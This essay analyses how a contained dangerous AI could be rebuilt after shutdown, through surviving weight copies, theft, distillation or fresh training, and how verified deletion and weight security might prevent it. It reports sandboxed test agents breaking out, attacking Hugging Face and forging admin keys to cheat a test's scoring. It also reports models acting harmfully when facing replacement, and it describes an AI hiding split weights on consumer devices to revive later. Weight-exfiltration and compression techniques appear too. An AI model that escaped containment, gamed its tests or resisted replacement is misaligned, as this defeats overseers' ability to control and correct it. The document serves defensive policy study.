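# Preventing a Dangerous AI System from Being Rebuilt after Containment

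## What containment leaves behind

Developers and governments can stop a dangerous AI system by switching off the computers that run it. However, copies may remain on other machines, and the people, methods and hardware that produced the system usually remain too, so someone could later bring it back. Preventing that return is a separate task from stopping the system. Nobody has yet had to contain a catastrophic AI system and then keep it from coming back, so the evidence comes from theory, smaller incidents with current AI, the history of other technologies and scenario exercises.

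David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, took part in one such exercise in Washington, D.C., and describes it in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The scenario followed *AI 2027*, a published forecast of rapid progress to superhuman AI, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. An AI system openly turned against human control, giving the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They responded by unplugging servers around the world. Locking everything down took a few months of game time, but by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players lost.

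The players did not play out the AI's comeback. At the end of the game, they assessed their position and largely agreed that the hidden system would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, whether by manipulating people, hacking or some means they had not thought of. The defeat therefore depends on how capable they assumed the system was, and a group that assumed a weaker one might have called the same position a win. Krueger adds that it did not help that the players had also switched off the other AI systems that might have competed with the hidden one.

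An exercise can expose the choices people make under pressure and the steps missing from their plans, and it does this better when repeated, but it cannot supply probabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the US research institute RAND, reports on four runs of a scenario in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years, enough to identify recurring patterns such as the destabilising effect of AI races. Krueger's account covers a single run and is valuable for exposing one specific gap, the months between the decision to shut down and the completion of the shutdown.

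### What survives a shutdown

Containment means stopping a dangerous AI system from acting freely, whether or not any copies remain. Neutralisation, which is harder, means removing the threat so thoroughly that it won't return when authorities lift emergency measures. A rebuild brings back the contained system, or one with the same dangerous abilities, from a copy or by new training. The players in Washington achieved containment at best.

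The most obvious thing that containment leaves behind is the model itself. Training, the long computation that produces a model, ends in a file of learned numbers called the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the finished model, a process called inference. A shutdown ends inference but leaves the file untouched. Developers copy that file to many machines to serve users, and they save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training. Even ending inference everywhere is harder than it sounds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them.

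Containment also leaves behind everything that went into making the weights. The developer still has the code, the training data and the training methods. The chips still work, and their owners have strong commercial reasons to keep using them. The staff still have tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not fully convey. The public also now knows that such a system can exist. The first developer had to try an approach that might have failed, whereas its rivals now know that one works and often know roughly which one.

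### Four routes back

Restarting a surviving copy is the quickest way to bring the system back. It takes far less compute (calculation, which uses specialised chips and time) than training did, and it requires no understanding of how the model works.

A theft or leak gives the weights to someone the shutdown order never reached. An intruder or employee might copy them before containment or in the confusion that follows. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because the developer has already let anyone download the weights and cannot recall them.

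Distillation does not require the original weights. A developer trains a second model on the first model's outputs until the second acquires similar abilities. The developer can use saved outputs, so an archive of the system's answers could be a starting point long after the system has stopped producing them.

Fresh training is the slowest and most expensive route, and the only one that needs nothing from the contained system. Its cost falls over time through algorithmic progress, as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability.

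| Route | What the rebuilder needs | Effect of deleting every copy the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a copy | Weights, software to run them, chips for inference | Closes the route, if no copy lies elsewhere |
| Theft or leak | Access to the weights, then the same as above | Closes it only if deletion comes before the theft |
| Distillation | Outputs of the system, a second model, some training compute | None, once someone has saved enough outputs |
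| Fresh training | Methods, data, skilled staff, large training compute | None |

Training a new model with the same recipe counts as a rebuild, even though a run that starts from different random values ends with different weights. The people who ordered the shutdown feared what the system could do, such as breaking into networks or evading its operators, and a second model that can do the same poses the same danger.

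For the purpose of prevention, a system's abilities determine whether it counts as a rebuild. The first system may have been dangerous because of how it behaved, and a retrained model with the same skills could well use them differently. But it would be unwise to rely on that, because whoever rebuilds the system also chooses its instructions and safeguards, and some people who might want it back would want it for the abilities that got it shut down.

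### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

Most work on AI safety concerns the time before an accident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what should happen afterwards, which is containment, then threat neutralisation, then recovery.

Containment in this scheme targets what an AI system needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. The measures grow with the threat. At the lowest level, responders isolate a system within a single facility. At the next, they cut off computing clusters and parts of the network. At the highest, they shut down power and production, which Gruetzemacher expects would affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. The AI may survive all of this and lose only its freedom to act.

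The system has to be neutralised before anyone relaxes these measures. Lifting them early, in Gruetzemacher's words, "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions", because containment removed the infrastructure the system ran on but not the system itself. If control was lost by accident, for instance because many AI agents were interacting faster than people could supervise them, the remedy may be as simple as disabling the mechanism that linked them. An adversarial system can be harder to neutralise, since it may have prepared for its own shutdown.

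Gruetzemacher describes a thought experiment in which an AI splits its weights into pieces and stores them on a large number of consumer devices. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors news and communications for signs that the emergency is ending. When the signs appear, the program reassembles the system and starts it with a prompt written before the shutdown. The revived AI would run slowly and inefficiently, but it would have information about how its first attempt failed. To do this, the AI would need considerable skill at hacking or persuasion to get access credentials for all those devices, and the foresight to get them in advance.

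Leaving some of the containment measures in place indefinitely would be sure to keep the system from being rebuilt. Power might return while networks stayed off, or governments might replace the network and computing hardware altogether. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. The temptation to reconnect would be strong, because the harm from containment grows every week and a dormant system shows no activity. Officials could not tell from the lack of activity whether the threat was gone or hiding, and proving that no copy remains is a hard technical problem. This is partly why Gruetzemacher wants societies to prepare for long shutdowns in advance, so that leaders will dare to order them.

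The view that containment does little more than gain time is older. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) used the word more narrowly, to mean isolating an advanced AI while researchers test it. They wrote that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety" and saw it as a tool for developing systems with sturdier properties, such as a disposition to let their makers correct them. They listed hiding dormant copies in device firmware among the things an unsafe AI might attempt. They also worried that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing product (software for isolating untrusted programs) they looked at.

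In both works, the party trying to undo containment is mainly the AI. Adding people who want the system back changes what neutralisation requires. Destroying the last copy would be enough against an AI acting alone, but a company that kept its training code, or an engineer who considers the shutdown a crime, could still turn to distillation or fresh training. The elaborate scheme with the consumer devices also becomes unnecessary if one sympathiser has the weights on a drive. Neutralisation no longer has a natural end point, because an inspector might conceivably establish that no copy exists but could never establish that nobody will try again.

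### The Hugging Face incident

The nearest real case, in July 2026, was far from catastrophic. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym, run on isolated virtual computers with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The agents, copies of the models working through long tasks with software tools, found flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They reached one another and the internet through it, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

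Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. Their main motive was to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat. The incident shows what competent responders can miss, but given that motive, it is no guide to how a system bent on its own survival would behave.

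The responders missed a good deal at first. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led them to the agents' activity, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and about a day later, on 8 July, agents were back on the internet by another path, with a new message board. OpenAI had treated the episode as a security breach, repaired the breach, and then put the same research model back to work on the same kind of task with access to the same kind of service.

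Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents on 13 July, but material they had left inside OpenAI was still usable. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across signing keys and forgery code that the earlier agents had stored in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The keys and code were enough for the second model to do this without the first model's weights or methods of attack.

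OpenAI's second response went much further. On 20 July it blocked the ExploitGym test entirely, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and its weights were locked. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference on the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which was little used and had been missed in the earlier sweep. OpenAI missed it while searching its own machines, with full authority over them. An international search would be harder because it would involve owners with reasons to hide what they had.

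OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It did not report deleting the checkpoints. A developer may have good reasons to keep such a model for study, but METR's investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. METR's remit excluded the clean-up, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how secure the storage is. METR also did not examine whether the research model might have contributed indirectly to public models, for example by generating training data for them, which would be a form of distillation.

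GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in service, and METR used it to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Those protections are separate from the model, so someone running stolen weights could leave them off.

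The staff, the methods and the chips remained as well. In August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while smaller runs continued. It had also told responders to pause an agent's activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Babcock and his co-authors had given much the same warning nine years earlier. Faster pauses and better isolation make another escape less likely, but they don't stop other developers from building a similar system. OpenAI expected in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable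 capabilities. Anyone who wanted such a system would then not need the weights in OpenAI's restricted storage.

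## Surviving copies and proof of deletion

The checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked after the Hugging Face incident was easy to miss. Developers copy weights at almost every stage of a model's life cycle, and the copies accumulate without anyone intending harm.

### Where the copies are

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips at once, and different groups of chips hold their own copies of the weights. Checkpoints, which let a run resume after a crash, add more copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that training has already spread copies across many separate chips before anyone uses the finished model.

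Releasing a model creates more copies of its weights, because the developer loads them onto servers in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. Engineers also make compressed versions that cost less to run and versions fine-tuned with extra training for particular tasks. Either kind may keep the abilities that later lead to a shutdown. Backup software copies any weights stored on the systems it covers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart, who leads work on a security standard for AI developers, expected developers to scale this back.

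A shutdown order stops the servers running the model, but each keeps its copy of the model file until someone erases it. Checkpoints and backups were never running, so a drop in activity doesn't show whether they still exist. Deleting copies on a partner's machines requires the partner's cooperation. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers, urged companies to deal carefully with any partner that has access to the weights. The most drastic technical step in the plan was decommissioning, which covers destroying a model's data and associated systems by deleting files or physically wrecking equipment. The plan noted that guidance on how to decommission an AI model was scarce.

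A developer could delete a model more reliably by keeping a register of every copy from the first checkpoint onward and checking deletions against it. With such a register, OpenAI would probably have found its stray checkpoint sooner. But a register lists only recorded copies, and an unrecorded one is easy to hide. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can then run on a cluster of just a few.

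### Why deletion is hard to prove

Verified deletion means proving to a distrustful outsider that no copy of the weights remains, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. Suppose one government has a dangerous model deleted and a rival government wants proof. The rival's inspectors would have to account for every copy made during training and deployment, and any made in secret. They could ask for logs of the whole training run that the developer cannot alter, but these would not show whether someone had recovered the weights through a side channel, meaning the physical signals that chips give off as they compute. The developer could attempt this more easily than any outside spy because it owns the hardware. A government that had deleted every copy might therefore be unable to prove it.

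Barnett concludes that creating such a model should at least trigger monitoring of the developer's chips and continued surveillance for weights leaving its premises. Even this could come too late if a copy left before the surveillance began, which is one of the main reasons Barnett would prefer that governments prevent the training.

The argument shows a gap in present methods but doesn't prove that nobody could ever close it. Barnett cites research on side channels but gives no example of anyone recovering a frontier model through one, and better-shielded hardware might make such recovery impractical. The point about timing is harder to answer, because inspecting machines today cannot rule out a copy that somebody made last month.

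How much proof of deletion is needed depends on who must be convinced. A company's board might accept a careful, signed inventory. A rival state that thought the model could decide a war would not accept it, and might therefore keep its own version of the system.

### Erasing, logging and shredding

Computer scientists have a method for proving that a particular device has erased its memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the usual approach, in which a verifier makes the device fill its memory with meaningless data. In the simplest version, the verifier sends a random sequence as large as the device's writable memory and asks for it back. A device that returns the whole sequence had no room to keep its earlier contents.

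The device can cheat if another machine helps it, for instance by storing the sequence for it. Most of these protocols therefore assume that the verifier has isolated the device. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols and proves them secure even if an outside machine helps the device, as long as the connection between the two is relatively slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first empirical tests of such protocols, which found them feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds.

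Those protocols are meant for cheap internet-connected gadgets that may carry malware, and they are much harder to apply to a data centre. Sending a petabyte (1,000 TB) of random data at 10 gigabits per second takes about nine days, not counting the time the device needs to send it back. Machines in a data centre also have very fast links to one another, so inspectors would have to disconnect them first. Solid-state drives keep spare blocks that ordinary write commands do not reach. Even a flawless result would show only that one device no longer holds the weights.

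Secure logs could help inspectors work out which devices to check. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are a proposed kind of chip security that would let a data centre's owner produce trustworthy records of what its chips did. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an owner who recorded nearly all significant work in this way could show that no significant forbidden work had taken place there. If the records were kept from the first day of training, they might also show where the weights had gone. They would not show what happened in data centres without the hardware.

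Physically destroying a drive in front of witnesses avoids the problem of spare blocks, since nobody can read a shredded drive, but it does not remove copies held elsewhere. In July 2013, two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched staff of the Guardian newspaper destroy computers that held files leaked by Edward Snowden. The editor had already told officials that copies existed abroad, and reporting based on the files continued.

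If the developer is willing and has few sites and a complete log, combining these methods could give good assurance about every copy on the list. An inspector who suspects that an unlisted copy exists would have to rely on interviews, informants and espionage.

Some developers might offer to keep the model and remove only the dangerous knowledge, a technique known as unlearning. Outsiders would find that even harder to check. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that the outputs of a model trained by gradient descent (the standard method, which makes repeated small adjustments) cannot show that the model has lost particular data. An edited model can pass every test of its outputs while the information stays in its earlier layers. The experiments used image classifiers, not language models, so they show the problem on a small scale.

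### Legal orders to delete models

Regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models, for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms as well as the improperly used data. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from an app for children. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to direct third parties to delete their copies.

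The FTC checked compliance mainly through written records. Companies had to confirm the deletion in a written statement, under penalty of perjury, and the agency could then demand further records and interview staff. Companies that break an order can face heavy fines. These checks relied on companies being honest, which was enough because the maker of a photo app has little reason to risk a perjury charge over an old facial-recognition model.

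Written assurances of deletion have failed when the data was worth keeping. Facebook obtained written assurances that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had deleted personal data taken from millions of Facebook users, but in 2018 journalists found that copies still existed. In 2019, after the consultancy had filed for bankruptcy, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. A copy of an AI system that could win a war or dominate a market would be worth far more than that data, and no fine would outweigh its value.

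The FTC's orders also left the companies free to train new models on data they had obtained lawfully. This was reasonable because the FTC wanted to deny companies the benefit of data they should not have used, but an order meant to stop a rebuild would also have to cover retraining.

### How well developers guard the weights

Deletion comes too late if a thief already has a copy, so its value depends on how secure the weights were before the shutdown. The usual yardstick comes from RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

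| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, believes neither company has fully reached even that level, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). She said doing better would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow the companies'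 research.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, objecting that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It also wrote that every other frontier developer falls short in the same way. If either company had to shut down a dangerous model today, it could not rule out that a foreign intelligence service already had the weights.

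Two incidents in October 2026 tested other parts of the companies' defences. The trade publication eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights. TechSpot reported that police had arrested an engineer at OpenAI accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty. The weights were apparently out of reach in both cases, which is reassuring, although neither incident is known to have involved a serious attempt to take them.

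Governments that wanted to rely on a developer's security would also have to check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors may easily confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent the theft of chips, but that model weights require much higher security, which is harder to confirm. Chips are easier to secure partly because a thief would need a lorry to take a large cluster. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated weight security as only moderately ready for use, meaning that it still needed significant work.

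A non-profit task force that Thiergart leads has begun to define what level 5 would require. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would keep weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave would sit in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only staff with the highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and only in pairs. The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. Keeping weights in enclaves would also make deletion easier to verify, since inspectors could start from a short list of buildings.

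### Slowing a theft

The draft standard also takes advantage of the size of the weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data can leave, even if an intruder had defeated the software defences unnoticed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the minimum time to transfer it, in seconds, is 8 trillion divided by the permitted rate in bits per second. Compressing the file reduces that time in proportion to the reduction in size.

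| Limit on outbound data | 1 TB, uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 19 months | 3 months |

Compression weakens the protection offered by a limit of 10 megabits per second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that a thief could shrink a model much further than developers do for everyday use, because the thief can use more training afterwards to repair the damage. The paper estimates that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is achievable, enough to cut some thefts from months to days.

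The paper's evidence is better for lower levels of compression. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair, it scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. The paper reports this as 16-fold compression, though from the usual 16 bits it is nearer 14-fold. A model with 7 billion parameters, repaired with far less training, dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% at about sevenfold compression. The highest figure, 160-fold for a model with 70 billion parameters, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, because the researchers lacked the resources for full tests of what the model could still do. A defender setting a limit today should assume 16-fold compression and leave a margin for more.

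Delaying a theft helps only if someone is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection per day, at which a 100-day transfer would go unnoticed about 90% of the time. At 5% per day, it would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time. They also tested a hidden watermark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It takes a fraction of a second to add and survived modest further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Investigators could use the watermark to identify which data centre a recovered copy came from, though it cannot stop a theft.

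Theft of a model's weights is difficult to detect because a model that serves the public has to send out data all day, and a thief in control of the server could hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed rerunning requests on a separate, trusted machine and looking for answers that differ by more than normal computing noise can explain. They estimate that this would increase the time a thief trying to avoid detection needs to take a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days.

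Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that a simple alarm using the earlier paper's thresholds went off in nearly every run of 250 innocent responses. Their method adds up weak evidence across many responses, and it raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every simulated thief who lacked the random values the server uses to pick words, typically within 6 to 14 responses. Some simulated thieves who had those values leaked the weights slowly enough to go undetected for all 250 responses.

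According to the same paper, leaks this slow could still carry small secrets. This matters for a model in storage, where the encryption key may be all that protects a file somebody copied earlier. A cap on outbound data also can't stop a person from walking out with a drive, so the draft standard combines it with guards, vetting and the two-person rule.

### Open release

Once a developer publishes the weights, none of these defences applies. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their incident plan because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, since thousands of people may download the files and many could run them on small, unmonitored clusters.

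Barnett sees slightly more hope where a developer has shared the weights only with a limited group, because the authorities might step in before the weights spread further. The history of Meta's LLaMA language models suggests they would have little time. Meta began offering the weights to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta sent takedown requests to websites but could not recover the copies people had already made.

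The leak did no catastrophic harm because LLaMA was not that capable, but it shows that a rule about who may hold the weights works only if everyone who holds them follows it. Open release is now routine, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes China as having embraced it. If a developer discovered a dangerous ability in an open model months after release, it could do little more than withdraw the download page and warn people.

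### Deleting or preserving a contained system

A developer that still controls all the copies has to decide whether to keep one. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledges to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which included interviewing the model about its retirement, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

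Anthropic gave several reasons for its promise to preserve model weights. Researchers still have things to learn from old models, and some users value them. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make retirement less threatening to them. The reason it called most speculative is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the ethics of digital minds, welcomes the promise as a precedent but doubts how much preservation does for the models directly.

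Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights names no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom grants that the reasons for the pledge are considerable, but worries that Anthropic could discover extreme abilities in a model it has already deployed, for instance in building biological weapons. He argues that keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. He considers this situation plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the pledge. He also rejects preserving models to keep them from misbehaving, because he thinks nobody should deploy an AI that people are afraid to annoy.

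The best reason to delay deleting a contained system is to investigate it. Responders need to know what the system did, whether it hid copies of itself and which of its abilities a successor might share. If it stored pieces of its weights on other people's devices, as in Gruetzemacher's thought experiment, studying the original may be the quickest way to find them. But this justifies a delay only while somebody is investigating. OpenAI kept its research model in storage where, by its own account, even its researchers could not query it. During that time, the model could still be stolen, and the company was learning nothing from the model itself.

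The risk of theft also grows the longer a copy is stored. For example, if the chance of theft were 1% each year, it would be about 18% over 20 years. A stored copy also gives people who campaign for the release of retired models something specific to demand. Deletion removes these risks but cannot be undone. Nobody can yet prove deletion to outsiders, so a rival government may still assume that a copy exists.

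One of Haggstrom's readers suggested a compromise in which the weights are stored in an offline, high-security facility where safety researchers can study the model, with a fixed date for permanent deletion. This seems the most sensible option for a system that is dangerous but still poorly understood. The developer would have to justify any extension, and could cite welfare concerns in doing so. For a system whose escape could kill millions, the date should come as soon as investigators have what they need to search for other copies. Inspectors could then watch the developer destroy a known set of drives in one building, though they would still have to trust that nobody had copied the weights before they were stored there.

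## Rebuilding without the original weights

Even if no copy of the weights is left on any server, backup or stolen drive after a shutdown, someone could train another model on outputs the system produced earlier, or train a new one from scratch with similar methods. AI developers already do both to keep up with one another, so most of the evidence about this kind of rebuilding comes from ordinary competition.

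### What outputs can teach

The second model that distillation requires is easy to find because anyone can download a capable open-weight one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways developers use a stronger model to train a weaker one. They collect the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, and they have it write training problems with answers, remove errors from other training data, and grade the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning.

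DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published some of the clearest measurements in January 2025. It trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model, R1. For comparison, it trained one model by trial and reward alone, without R1's outputs. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
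|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Copy with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Copy with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Copy with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| 32 billion parameters, without R1's outputs | 47.0 | 55.0 |

The largest copy in the table kept about nine-tenths of R1's maths score with about a twentieth of its parameters, and clearly beat a model of the same size trained only on its own attempts. The smallest copy kept much less, and its 33.8% on the four-option science questions is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

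DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning and discard the wrong answers. Outsiders usually see less, and early attempts to copy ChatGPT from its answers did worse. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that the copies imitated ChatGPT's confident style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little or not at all on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. They concluded that starting from a better base model would help more than collecting more answers.

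Base models have since improved, and a few good examples can now raise their performance substantially. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained an open model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same maths competition rose from 27% to 57%, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the model presumably knew most of it already and learned how to apply it. Distillation seems to work best when the second model already has the relevant knowledge. It does less to supply knowledge that the model lacks and the outputs never mention.

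Nobody outside the companies has measured how much ability frontier models gain from data copied from other models. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but this might be because those skills are easier to copy or because Chinese developers care more about them.

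### The campaigns of 2026

The scale of the copying is better documented. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to CNAS. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that R1 was trained on only 6.4 billion tokens in the stage where the model imitates good solutions.

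Anthropic later reported larger figures. In a June letter to two US senators, it said actors linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added together.

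OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation, begun by early July, to extract the models' protected reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer. The operators obtained it by manipulating the models in conversation, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. Weight security of the kind RAND's levels describe would not have stopped them, because they didn't need the weights.

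Both companies gain from portraying their rivals as copyists, and the number of exchanges measures a rival's effort rather than the ability it gained. The US government has sided with the companies. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies. Some of its details look doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they came out in August and September 2025. CNAS argues more indirectly that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to put this much effort into something that did not help them. That is persuasive, but distillation can be worth the effort and still produce a copy much less capable than the original.

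### Working from an archive

After a shutdown, nobody can ask the system anything new, but its saved answers could still be used to train another model. DeepSeek's smaller models made large gains by learning from a fixed set of examples. At the peak rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, collecting 16 million exchanges would take less than six days. A system that had served the public for even a few weeks could therefore leave behind a large archive, spread among customers, resellers and the developer's logs. Some of it might be public, like WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that researchers released in 2024.

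Unlike a live model, an archive of the original model's outputs cannot grade the new model's attempts or explain a mistake that nobody made before the shutdown. This rules out one of the four uses that CNAS describes and limits another. Distillers seem to value live access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

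An archive also contains only what people asked for and the system agreed to provide. If filters blocked requests for help with hacking or biological weapons, the saved outputs would include few good examples of such help. They could still include plenty of programming and long-range planning, which someone could later combine with specialised training. Strong filters don't deter all distillers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers eight months of misuse, reports only one case involving the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case was distillation.

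The research model behind the Hugging Face incident was never released, so outsiders had little chance to collect its outputs. OpenAI has the transcripts, which show agents finding and exploiting real flaws. An order to delete a model like this would also have to cover its transcripts, since they could be used to train another model. But investigators need them, so it is probably sensible to guard the transcripts as closely as the weights until the investigation ends.

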